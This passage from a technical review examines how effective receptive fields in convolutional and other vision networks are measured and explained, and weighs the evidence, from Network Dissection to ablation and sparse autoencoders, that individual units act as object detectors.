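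A ReLU passes a derivative back unchanged if the unit was active and replaces it with zero if it was not. To include ReLUs, Luo and colleagues assume that activations are symmetric around zero and that whether a unit is active is independent of the weights and of the derivatives arriving from above. Each layer then multiplies the variance by a constant. They give this constant as 1/4. A unit that is active half the time gives 1/2, but the shape of the map is the same either way.

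The result holds when a network has many similar layers with independent random weights and each layer contributes a small part of the total spread. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the overall distribution approaches a Gaussian, and the influence of a single pixel may deviate from it. Training adjusts all the weights together, so they are no longer independent.

Luo and colleagues checked the theory on artificial networks with 3×3 kernels. Networks without ReLUs had Gaussian effective receptive fields, whether the weights were equal or random. Adding ReLUs made the shapes slightly less regular, partly because a central unit that outputs zero has no gradient. Averaging over 100 sets of random weights and inputs made the maps smoother.

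They also plotted the field's size against the number of layers on logarithmic scales. Theory predicts a slope of 0.5 for the size and −0.5 for its ratio to the theoretical field's size, and the fitted slopes were 0.56 and −0.43. The second slope adds little independent evidence because the theoretical width grows almost in proportion to depth, which makes the second slope about 1 less than the first. With a slope of 0.56, doubling the depth makes the field 1.47 times as wide, compared with the predicted 1.41.

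They counted a pixel as part of the field if its value exceeded 4.55% of the central value, and described this cut-off as two standard deviations. But a Gaussian falls to 4.55% of its peak at about 2.5 standard deviations. A Gaussian field measured with this cut-off is 2.1 times as wide as the same field measured at half its maximum, which matters for comparisons with other work.

### The same count for AlexNet

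AlexNet has only eight layers up to pool5, but we can still add up the variances. A move of one position in a layer covers as many pixels as the product of the earlier strides, so we multiply the layer's variance by the square of that product. The table below shows the results if all weights are equal and each position in a pooling window is equally likely to hold the maximum. The last column repeats the widths that Zhou and colleagues measured in Places-CNN by covering parts of the image.

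| Layer | σ in pixels | Calculated width at half maximum | Measured width |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 4.5 | 11 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 13.8 | 33 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 19.0 | 45 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 23.1 | 54 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 29.6 | 70 | 72.0 |

The calculation uses no trained weights, but its result is within 8 pixels of the measured width at every layer. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the cut-off used to measure the widths is unknown. With random weights and absolute derivatives, the calculated width at pool5 would be about 98 pixels. Still, the wiring would produce roughly the observed pattern without any training, with the field growing from 18 to 72 pixels while covering a smaller and smaller share of the theoretical field. That would also explain why Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN have almost the same mean sizes.

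### Strides, dilation and skip connections

Luo and colleagues replaced three layers in a network of 15 ordinary convolutional layers. The effective receptive field grew considerably whether the new layers used a stride of 2 or dilations of 2, 4 and 8.

Counting paths shows why. In the original network, σ is √(15 × 2/3) ≈ 3.2 pixels. A layer with dilation α moves a path by α pixels instead of one, which multiplies the layer's contribution to the variance by α². The three dilated layers contribute (4 + 16 + 64) × 2/3 = 56 and the other twelve contribute 8, so σ rises to √64 = 8 pixels. The theoretical field grows proportionally less, from 31 pixels to 53. A layer with a stride of 2 doubles the length of every move in the layers above it, so it enlarges the field most when it comes early.

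The dilated network's field was rectangular. The layer with dilation 8 supplies two thirds of the total variance and has only three positions in each direction, so the sum is not made up of many small contributions, and the central limit theorem doesn't describe the field's shape well.

Skip connections make the effective field smaller because they let a path pass a layer without moving sideways. If half of the total path weight in each layer of the 20-layer example goes through a skip connection, the variance per layer halves and σ drops from 3.65 to 2.6 pixels. The theoretical field stays 41 pixels wide because the longest path still exists. *Dropout*, which switches off random units during training, leaves the Gaussian shape unchanged.

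### How the field changes in training

Luo and colleagues compared effective receptive fields before and after training in two networks with skip connections. One network had 17 residual blocks (groups of layers bridged by a skip connection) and classified 32×32-pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 89% test accuracy. Its theoretical field was 74×74 pixels, larger than the images. Its effective field grew visibly during training but did not fill the image.

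The other network labelled each region of street scenes from the CamVid dataset, a task called semantic segmentation. It had 16 residual blocks, four steps that each halved the resolution, and a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels. The effective field's diameter grew from about 100 pixels before training to nearly 150 afterwards. If we treat the effective field as a disc, it grew from 3% of the theoretical field's area to 7%.

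In the path-counting model, moving weight towards the edges of the filters would widen the field, but not enough to explain all of the growth. For a 3-wide filter with positive weights, the variance of one move is at most 1, compared with 2/3 for equal weights, so σ can increase by a factor of at most 1.22, whereas the field in the segmentation network grew by a factor of 1.5. Training may also have strengthened the convolutions relative to the skip connections, which would widen the field further. Two networks are too few to establish that fields generally grow in training, or by how much.

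Because networks started with small effective receptive fields, Luo and colleagues suspected that the usual random initialisation was a poor choice. They tried initialising each filter with smaller weights in the middle and larger ones at the edges. In a few runs on CIFAR-10, training was 30% faster, but the benefit was not consistent. Putting all the weight in the four corners of each filter maximises the effective receptive field but slows learning because so many weights start at zero.

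Later work also found that the architecture sets the field before training. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) studied models that predict a function from a few known points. Within each benchmark, untrained models had nearly the same fields regardless of the input distribution. After training, the convolutional models in the comparison still had local fields, while the fields of the paper's own models adapted to the task.

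Some tasks require a small effective receptive field. Lan and colleagues trained a network to predict how the grains in a metal grow, a process in which each point depends only on its surroundings. They used the gradient measure to check that the network had learned this local dependence.

### Small changes and large changes

The gradient describes a unit's response to tiny changes in the input, whereas covering makes large changes. The choice of inputs also differs, since Luo and colleagues average the gradient over ordinary or random inputs, while Zhou and colleagues apply covering to the images that a unit responds to most.

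The gradient map and the discrepancy map can differ greatly when a unit's response levels off. Suppose s measures how much of a wheel is visible, and a unit's activation is min(s, 10), which rises with s up to 10 and stays there. In one of the unit's top images, s is 30. A tiny change to any pixel might move s to 29.9 or 30.1, but the activation stays at 10, so the derivative is zero for every pixel and the gradient map is blank. A patch over the hub that lowers s to 5 also lowers the activation to 5, so the discrepancy map marks the hub. In an ordinary photograph with a half-hidden wheel, s might be 6, and the gradient map would then mark the wheel too.

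Gradients can also mark places that covering misses. For example, a unit might output 5 plus 100 times the difference between two neighbouring pixels. On a plain wall, its derivatives are 100 and −100, but a grey patch over both pixels leaves the difference at zero and the activation at 5. The gradient shows that an edge there would change the activation. In the earlier example of a unit that takes the larger of two wheel values, covering understates the importance of the stronger wheel, whereas the gradient assigns the full effect to it. Both methods ignore the weaker wheel.

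The choice of images matters most for selective units. A unit that responds only to lamps outputs zero on most photographs, and its gradient after the ReLU is also zero on them, so only the few photographs that activate the unit contribute to an average over ordinary images. This is a minor problem when comparing whole networks, the main use of the gradient measure, but it makes top images better for finding out what one unit responds to.

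### Mapping the same units in several ways

Fu mapped the receptive fields of units in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 by several methods. He made his reference maps with *guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient that also discards negative derivatives at every ReLU. For each unit, he averaged these maps over the 100 image patches that excited it most, and made separate maps from the patches that suppressed it most. He notes that discarding negative derivatives could make a field look smaller than it is.

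The bell-shaped fields in AlexNet's conv3 to conv5 surprised him because they were centred and differed little from unit to unit. He therefore repeated the measurement by covering parts of the image, which uses no gradients. The almost perfect agreement mentioned earlier is the correlation between the covering maps and the sum of his two guided maps, one for excitation and one for suppression.

This is good evidence about where the fields lie but weaker evidence about their size. As Fu warns, correlation overstates the similarity of maps that are mostly near zero. For example, two bell curves with the same centre, one a quarter wider than the other, have a correlation of about 0.98. Both methods also used the images with the strongest responses, so the comparison doesn't show whether ordinary images would give the same fields.

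Mapping with bars did much worse beyond the early to middle layers. Fu measured the overlap between each bar map and the reference map as *intersection over union*, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. In AlexNet and VGG16, the average overlap was highest at the second convolutional layer and then declined. In ResNet18, it peaked at the sixth and showed no clear trend, which he thinks may be related to the skip connections.

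The correlation between field centres in AlexNet's deeper layers is low partly because the reference centres vary so little, with nearly all of them close to the middle. But the bar maps wrongly show the centres as widely scattered.

Colour accounts for only some of the failures. With coloured bars, Fu could correctly map the conv3 unit that responds to a magenta spot, but the maps still got worse with depth. A unit's sensitivity to colour did not predict how well black and white bars mapped it. He also tried patches of striped grating, but these left large overlapping circles in the maps because only part of each patch excited the unit. He concludes that many deeper units need a combination of texture, colour and shape that no simple stimulus supplies. Physiologists who map deeper visual areas with bars may also place fields wrongly, and they have no reference map to check against.

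### Large kernels, transformers and state-space models

The Gaussian result depends on many layers of small, similar filters. Much recent work on vision uses other designs, including convolutional networks with very wide kernels, such as 31×31. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) compares gradient maps of several networks, each averaged over 1,000 images. ResNet-101, a deep network built mainly from 3×3 filters, has a small field that fades smoothly from the centre. Two networks with large kernels, SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T, have wider fields that do not follow a Gaussian. We would expect this from path counting, because a few wide filters with unequal weights can give the field their own shape.

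Wang and Xi argue that a Gaussian shape near the centre matters more for accuracy than a wide field, and propose a network that combines kernels of sizes 7, 9 and 11. In one version of the network, those kernels gave 82.7% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, while kernels of sizes 27, 29 and 31 gave 81.8%. This test changes kernel size as well as the field's shape, so it cannot isolate the effect of shape. In another comparison, they describe UniRepLKNet-T's field as less Gaussian than SLaK-T's, yet UniRepLKNet-T is more accurate, at 83.2% against 82.5%, which they attribute to its larger field. Their account is hard to refute if either shape or size can explain a result. They also judge the shapes from pictures, without fitting a Gaussian.

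Vision transformers depart further from the assumptions. They divide the image into patches, and in each layer a patch can take in information from any other patch, however distant, through *attention*, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) maps the effective receptive fields of seven trained networks over the ImageNet validation images. The field of the transformer DeiT-S has a strong central region and a weak response across the rest of the image. Skip connections may explain the central region, since they carry each patch's own content directly to later layers. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) also reports a central but global field for DeiT-S, and a local one for Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows.

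*State-space models* process the patches in sequence and carry a running summary from one to the next, so the scan order affects the field. VMamba-T scans the image in several directions, and both papers find horizontal and vertical streaks in its map. *SF-Mamba* (2026) examined MambaVision, which scans in only one direction. At the central position, its scanning layers receive information from the lower part of the image only through the convolutions. This cuts the field off on one side, so it is not Gaussian, however many layers the network has.

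The Gaussian account describes ordinary convolutional networks reasonably well, but not these other designs. Each of the four papers proposes its own network and presents that network's field as an advantage, but they disagree about which shape is best. Wang and Xi want influence to fade smoothly from the centre, whereas *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* presents its network's even spread of influence over the whole image as a strength. Both papers report 84.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for their models of about 30 million weights, which gives no reason to prefer either shape.

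## What makes a unit an object detector

A receptive field marks the part of an image that affects a unit. To call the unit a lamp detector, we also need to know what that part must contain for the unit to activate. Researchers have relied on four kinds of evidence: agreement among the images that activate the unit most, overlap between its activations and outlined objects, its misses and false alarms over a whole dataset, and how much worse the network performs when they switch the unit off. The tests later in this list are generally stricter, but the four tests measure different things, so a unit can pass a later test and fail an earlier one.

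### Agreement among the top images

Zhou and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, to label the units of Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, each cropped to the region that caused the activation. The worker described in their own words what the regions had in common, marked those that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as exceptions before they could submit.

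A unit's *precision* is the share of its images that fit the theme. Zhou and colleagues kept units with a precision above 75%, or more than 45 of the 60 images, and about 60% of the units in each layer passed. One pool5 unit in Places-CNN, labeled "lamp", has a precision of 84%, so it counts as a lamp detector. Another, labeled "dinner table", has a precision of only 60%, so it does not count. The theme must also be an object, because a unit in an early layer can respond just as consistently to horizontal lines.

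A broad name fits more images than a narrow one. If the exceptions to "dinner table" were mostly desks and counters, the label "furniture" might have put the unit above 75%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example in which a unit is active for two dogs and a cat and inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" is the right label, but "animal" also fits all three active images, so both get a perfect score.

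They then tested 18 ways of scoring labels on units of vision and language models. In one test, they took a good label and randomly added images to those that counted as examples of it, doubling their number. A reliable score should fall. Agreement among top images did not fall for any unit. When they instead removed half of the examples, it fell for 99% of units. The measure can therefore detect a label that is too narrow but not one that is too broad. (Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

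Another way to use people's judgement requires no label. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues in which participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least. They then tried to pick out the image that excites the unit, and the unit's score is the percentage who chose correctly. The score measures how well people can predict the unit's response, but they may do so from a colour or texture, so a high score doesn't make the unit an object detector.

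Units look much less like object detectors when they are judged by synthetic images. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Ella Gale and colleagues used a generator to make 100 images that strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Volunteers looked for an object, animal or place that the images had in common. At least 80% of volunteers found one for only 4.3% of conv5 units. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% pass rate, which includes units for colours and textures. Some of the generated images may also have been unclear even if the unit was selective.

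### Overlap with outlined objects

Hiring workers for every unit becomes expensive in large networks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) replaces the workers with Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts. People had already outlined objects, parts and materials in these images, and software had named the colour of every pixel. The paper's method, *Network Dissection*, measures how well each unit outlines each concept.

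The method first finds a threshold T_k for each unit k, such that the unit's activation exceeds T_k at 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. If M_k(x) is this region in image x and L_c(x) is the region with label c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

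where the bars count pixels. The method adds up the counts over the images before dividing, and it leaves out images that have no labels of the same type as c. A unit counts as a detector for c if the score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, it takes the label with the highest score.

The enlargement uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between neighbouring positions with weighted averages. It centres each activation on its receptive field but ignores the empirical field's size. In AlexNet's conv5, positions are 16 pixels apart, so if a lamp 60 pixels square activates only one position, the enlarged activation drops to zero within 16 pixels on every side. The region then fits inside a 32-pixel square and covers at most 28% of the lamp. A copy of an empirical field 70 pixels wide would cover the whole lamp and give an IoU of 73%. Neighbouring positions are usually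 active too, which makes the interpolated region larger, but the score still depends on how the activations are spaced as well as on what the unit detects.

A cut-off of 0.04 allows a lot of error. If a unit's regions and the lamps have the same total area, the unit reaches 0.04 when only 7.7% of its active area falls on lamps. Still, the cut-off is well above chance. A unit that was active at random on 0.5% of the pixels would have an expected IoU of at most 0.005 for any concept, however common.

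*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that the evidence is weak. The best units that the researchers show reach an IoU of only about 30%, and few units in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, exceed 4% for any concept. About three quarters of the concepts match no unit.

The fixed threshold partly explains the low scores. Because a unit counts as active on 0.5% of pixels, a perfect detector of lamps that cover 0.1% of the pixels would score 0.1/0.5 = 20%. A perfect detector of walls that cover 15% would score 0.5/15 = 3.3% and fail. The best possible score therefore depends on how much of the images a concept occupies, so an IoU of 20% doesn't mean that the unit is wrong 80% of the time.

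Zhou, Bau and colleagues respond to concerns about the cut-off by saying that changing it alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether a particular unit with an IoU of 0.05 should have its label.

Human raters also judged the labels. They saw a unit's top image patches with either a human description or the method's label, without knowing which. For interpretable units in conv5, human descriptions received 91% positive votes and the method's labels received 71%. In conv1, the figures were 82% and 37%. Some disagreements came from word choice. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "windows" where the method gave "chequered", and for another, "horizontal lines" where it gave "crosswalk". A unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden gets a low score even if people can easily name the concept.

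*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses a later version of the method, which raises the share of active positions to 1% and replaces the human outlines with ones drawn by a segmentation network. This made it possible to test 1,825 concepts, but the segmentation network's mean IoU with human outlines of objects is only 23.4%. IoUs from the two versions of the method are not comparable.

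### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a collection of 100,000 images includes 5,000 with lamps, and all 60 of a unit's top images show lamps. Its precision on those 60 images is 100%. At a threshold that marks clear activity, it fires on 500 of the lamp images and 300 of the others. Its *hit rate*, the share of lamp images it fires on, is 10%, so we could not use it to find lamps. If we count whole images instead of pixels, its IoU is 500/5,300, or about 0.09, which would pass the Network Dissection cut-off.

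The problem may lie in the label as much as in the unit. Zhou and colleagues found several lamp units in pool5 of Places-CNN, each for a particular kind of lamp. If the unit responds to almost every bedside lamp with a cloth shade, these make up 10% of lamps, and it responds to few others, then it is a poor detector of lamps in general but a good detector of that kind of lamp. We need to check its responses to the other 90% to know whether this is the case.

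Gale and colleagues made such counts for AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and analysed 233 units from conv5, 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7. The strictest of their several measures requires every image of one class to activate the unit more than any image of any other class. None of the units met this criterion. A unit that did would be called *localist*, or in neuroscience a "grandmother cell", after an imagined brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

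Another measure compares average activations. The *class selectivity index* is

(μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other),

where μ_A is the unit's mean activation on the images of class A and μ_other is its mean on the rest. *Informedness* uses a threshold instead. It is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, where the false-alarm rate is the share of images outside the class that exceed the threshold. Gale and colleagues choose the class and threshold that make it largest. An informedness of 1 means perfect detection and 0 means that the unit is no better than chance.

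These measures give very different impressions of one fc6 unit, number 1199, which responds to Monarch butterflies:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among the 60 top images | 98% |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Highest informedness | 0.82 |
| Monarchs that activate the unit enough to be in the top 60 | 59 of 1,241, or 5% |
| Monarchs with an activation of zero | 72 of 1,241, or 6% |

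This unit is a Monarch detector by the 2014 standard. Gale and colleagues disagree, because Monarch images produce activations across the unit's whole range, including zero. They also looked for the unit that could pick out the most images of a class before making its first mistake. The best one, an fc7 unit that also responds to Monarchs, picked out only 8% of the Monarch images.

They report that over 99% of the images above unit 1199's best threshold are not Monarchs. This figure is high mostly because Monarchs are rare, making up only 1,241 of the 721,536 images. If the threshold admitted 94% of the Monarchs and 12% of everything else, an informedness of 0.82, about 1,170 Monarchs and 86,000 other images would exceed it. Nearly 99% of the images above the threshold would then be false alarms. With equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, the same threshold would give 11% false alarms.

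Bau and colleagues present an airplane unit much more favourably, calling it an object detector. It is unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, which they trained to recognise 365 scene categories. Its IoU for airplanes is 9.0%. With a single threshold, it separates ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998 with a *balanced accuracy* of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else. If those two accuracies are equal, about 99% of the ImageNet photographs that activate it above the threshold are not airplanes either. It is about as good a detector as the Monarch unit, which the other paper does not call an object detector.

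Informedness can be misleadingly high when a concept is rare. If Monarchs make up 0.2% of the images, other butterflies make up 0.5%, and a unit responds to every butterfly and nothing else, its hit rate for the label "Monarch" is 100% and its false-alarm rate is 0.5%. Its informedness is therefore 0.995, even though most of the images that activate it show other butterflies. Oikarinen and colleagues tested an equivalent measure by removing half of a concept's examples at random. The score fell noticeably for only 64% of units, while IoU fell for 94%. IoU also fell for nearly all units when they added false examples, so it passed both tests.

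Gale and colleagues also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. One VGG-16 unit with an IoU of 0.15 had 53 buses among its top 100 images, about 177 times as many as expected by chance. A GoogLeNet unit with an IoU of 0.11 had none, although its average activation was still much higher for buses (72.5) than for other images (22.8). Something else in ImageNet evidently activates this unit even more strongly, and may be rare or unlabelled in Broden. The unit therefore passes the overlap test but fails the supposedly easier test of agreement among top images.

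Their results partly reflect the labels they used. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm. Their precision test also considered only ImageNet classes, while the workers in 2014 could write anything. A unit that responds consistently to wheels would do badly on their test and well on the 2014 one.

Gale and colleagues say that how many misses to accept in an object detector is a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit responds to more than half of the examples and most of the images it responds to are examples. The lamp unit above fails the first condition, and the Monarch and airplane units fail the second at the thresholds that give their best scores.

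### Switching units off

A unit could respond perfectly to lamps and still have almost no effect on the output if the next layer's weights on it are near zero. To measure this effect, we can *ablate* the unit, usually by setting its whole feature map to zero, and see how the network's performance changes.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared each unit's class selectivity index with the damage caused by ablating that unit. It used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, meaning that ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced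 most of this negative correlation, while later layers showed no relation. The paper warns that studying highly selective units could be misleading.

This result weakens the case for object detectors less than it seems to, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for output classes. Suppose a unit responds only to people, and people appear in half of all scene categories. If its average activation is 10 in those categories and zero in the others, their selectivity index is about (10 − 5)/(10 + 5), or 0.33. The unit would count as unselective even if it detected every person. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that the result may not carry over to it.

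They also measured the loss of accuracy over all classes together, which can hide large losses in a few. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy by 20 points for 5 classes out of 1,000, overall accuracy drops only 0.1 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply that shares three authors with Network Dissection, confirmed that removing a single unit hardly affects overall accuracy but found that it significantly lowers accuracy for some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found some units that mattered to most classes, some that mattered to particular classes and some that did not matter.

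Bau and colleagues measured how removing units from the VGG-16 scene network affected its accuracy on one class at a time. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on the training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on other images. The task was to tell the class from all the others, and chance accuracy was 50%.

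The four most important units for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy on the full task with 365 categories fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units kept and the other 492 removed, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Across the 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6%.

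The most important units for many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores. This makes it less likely that the labels are accidental, but the ablation does not test them directly. The researchers chose the units by their importance for ski resorts and looked at the labels afterwards. A unit labeled "snow" could matter because it responds to any bright, smooth surface. Showing that removing it does the most damage on images with snow would be more convincing.

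In another experiment, Bau and colleagues chose units by their labels and then switched them off or on. They used a generative adversarial network, which produces images from random numbers, to draw outdoor scenes with churches. Removing the 20 units that overlapped most with trees reduced tree pixels by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. Forcing 20 door units on added doors to walls, but hardly ever to trees or the sky. These results confirm the labels more directly, though units in a generator help to draw objects rather than detect them.

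Redundancy can make a useful unit look unimportant. If six units respond to lamps, removing one leaves five, and the output may barely change. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* predicts such redundancy among the 37 airplane units in ResNet. It suggests that removing all of them would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes, because overlap scores don't measure a unit's function. In VGG-16, removing 20 units can be enough to destroy the network's ability to recognize one class, but those were the units with the greatest effect, not units that shared a label.

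Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its average did more damage to the network than replacing it with zero. This may be because zero is a normal value for a selective unit and indicates that its object is absent, while the average adds a faint signal to every image.

Importance alone cannot make a unit an object detector either. A unit that responds to overall brightness might damage hundreds of classes when removed.

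### Units that respond to several things

A *polysemantic* unit responds strongly to several unrelated things. Network Dissection gives possible examples in GoogLeNet. Unit 225 is active for horses and dogs, and unit 759 for white ellipsoids and jets.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe polysemanticity as an "or" between concepts. On this description, a label that names only one of the concepts is too narrow. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the horses and dogs in a dataset, and the horses cover the same total area as the dogs. The label "horse" has an IoU of 0.5, far above the cut-off, so Network Dissection counts the unit as a horse detector. The label "horse or dog" would have an IoU of 1. A test of agreement among the top images would reject "horse" if half of those images showed dogs, but not if the 60 strongest images all happened to show horses.

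Whether a unit is polysemantic depends on the available concepts, because a unit that seems to mix two concepts may have learned a single one that we have no word for. One unit responds to both horses and dogs, which share fur, four legs and a similar outline, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe it as responding to a generalisation. Another responds to white ellipsoids and jets, which might both be examples of a smooth white elongated shape, a concept for which Broden has no label.

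### Single units or combinations of units

A network can represent an object without a dedicated unit by using a *distributed code*, in which a pattern of activity over many units stands for the object and each unit takes part in many patterns. Neuroscientists have long debated how far the brain uses such a code. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence for a local code from recordings in the human medial temporal lobe, where some cells fired selectively for particular people, such as Jennifer Aniston.

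A code can also be local for objects but distributed for scenes. Zhou and colleagues describe objects as a distributed code for scenes, because beds, lamps and walls appear in different combinations in different scene categories. In the ski-resort experiment, for example, the network has no single ski-resort unit in its last convolutional layer, but depends on units for snow, mountains, houses and trees to recognize ski resorts.

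The task may determine how local the code is. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work, some of it by members of the same group, in which small recurrent networks developed localist units when they learned to recall several words at once, but not when they learned one word at a time. If two words activate overlapping patterns simultaneously, the mixture may be ambiguous, and separate units avoid this. AlexNet has to name only one thing per image, so it may have less need for such units. However, the recurrent networks were also much smaller than AlexNet, so size could explain the difference.

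A direction in a layer is a weighted sum of the units' activations, and a single unit is the direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. If single units have no special status, other directions should be just as easy to interpret. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested this with random *rotations*, which replaced the 256 activations of conv5 at each position with 256 weighted sums that kept all the information.

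With two units, one for lamps with activation L and one for dogs with activation D, a 45-degree rotation gives

r_1 = (L + D)/√2 and r_2 = (L − D)/√2.

Lamps and dogs both change r_1 and r_2, so neither new value is specific to lamps. The next layer can still recover L as (r_1 + r_2)/√2, so the rotation loses no information.

In an AlexNet trained on scenes, a full random rotation reduced the number of concepts with a matching unit by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. Retraining the layers above pool5 raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. The network could therefore do its task almost as well with far fewer interpretable units.

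This is good evidence that concepts line up with units more often than with random directions. A plausible reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes units different from other directions. The alignment also depends on training conditions. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation clearly reduced the number of detectors while slightly improving accuracy, and Morcos and colleagues found that it also lowered class selectivity.

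The rotation test says nothing about carefully chosen directions, however. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for these by learning how much each filter should contribute to a concept. If A_k(x) is the feature map of unit k for image x, the method uses the weighted sum

Σ_k w_k · A_k(x)

to mark the concept in the image. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares this approach with Network Dissection, which assigns each concept to one filter. It also uses a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 filters, the number that Fong and Vedaldi recommend as best for explaining objects. That suggests that the information about a typical object is spread over more than one unit but does not require the whole layer.

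A weighted sum has an advantage over the best single unit because it can always reproduce that unit by setting the other weights to zero. On the images used for fitting, the best weighted sum therefore can't do worse. A good fit shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses that combination. To test whether it does, we would need to remove the combination and measure the effect, as with a single unit.

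A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that searches for useful directions without starting from a list of concepts. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of these directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. It can have many more features than the layer has units, so it might separate a unit that responds to both horses and dogs into one feature for each. If it did this reliably, it would be better to name the features than the units.

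But a feature needs the same evidence for its name as a unit does. Oikarinen and colleagues define a unit broadly enough to include features, and point out that rarely active features are especially easy to mislabel. If a feature is active on few images, some scoring methods give almost the same score to a correct label and one that is far too broad. Work on language models often scores features on a mixture of top examples and random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 of each. When they added false examples, correlation, otherwise their most reliable measure, fell for only 60% of units, compared with nearly all units under uniform sampling.

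The scoring methods were also tested on units with known meanings, such as those in the final layer, to measure how well each method ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and agreement among top images 0.67, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlation probably does better because it uses the full range of activations instead of a threshold.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* applies automatic labelling to sparse autoencoders in vision models and adds a captioning step. Captions aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts like Broden's. But if a captioning model is given only the regions where a feature is most active, it has the same limitation as the workers in 2014, and its caption still has to be checked against images where the feature is inactive.

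## How object detectors emerge from training on classification

Places-CNN learned from photographs labeled only by scene, yet many of its pool5 units respond to particular objects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the task, since scenes consist largely of objects and a network can tell a bedroom from a kitchen by detecting beds and ovens. The network could also have relied on textures, overall layout or collections of small patches, all of which researchers had already used to describe scenes.

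A scene network is also easier to interpret than an object network, because the useful parts of a scene have names, such as bed, lamp and wall. In an object network, a unit might detect an important part of a face that has no name, since the useful parts may not be the eyes, nose and mouth.

### What the network needs to name a scene

Zhou and colleagues divided an image into segments and removed them one at a time until Places-CNN got the scene wrong. At each step, they removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct scene's score least. The *minimal image* is the last one the network classified correctly. To erase a segment, they edited the differences between neighbouring pixels, a computer graphics technique that can blend the surroundings into the gap.

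When software drew the segments, the minimal images of bedrooms usually still contained the bed. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the objects that people had outlined in SUN, which let them count what was left:

| Scene | Objects still present in the minimal images |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
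| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The amusement park figures add up to 189%. Few photographs show all three attractions, so each figure is probably a share of the images that contain the object.

Size alone is unlikely to explain the result for bedrooms, because walls often take up as much of the picture as the bed but remain in only 28% of cases. But Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the bed would remain if they removed segments in random order, so we can't tell how far above chance the bed's 87% is.

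The procedure also finds only one of several possible minimal images. Suppose either a bookcase or a pile of books is enough to identify a bookstore. Removing one barely lowers the score while the other is still there. The procedure first removes whichever lowers the score less, even if the difference is small, and the one that remains then looks essential. Books may therefore help identify a bookstore even in images where the procedure removed them.

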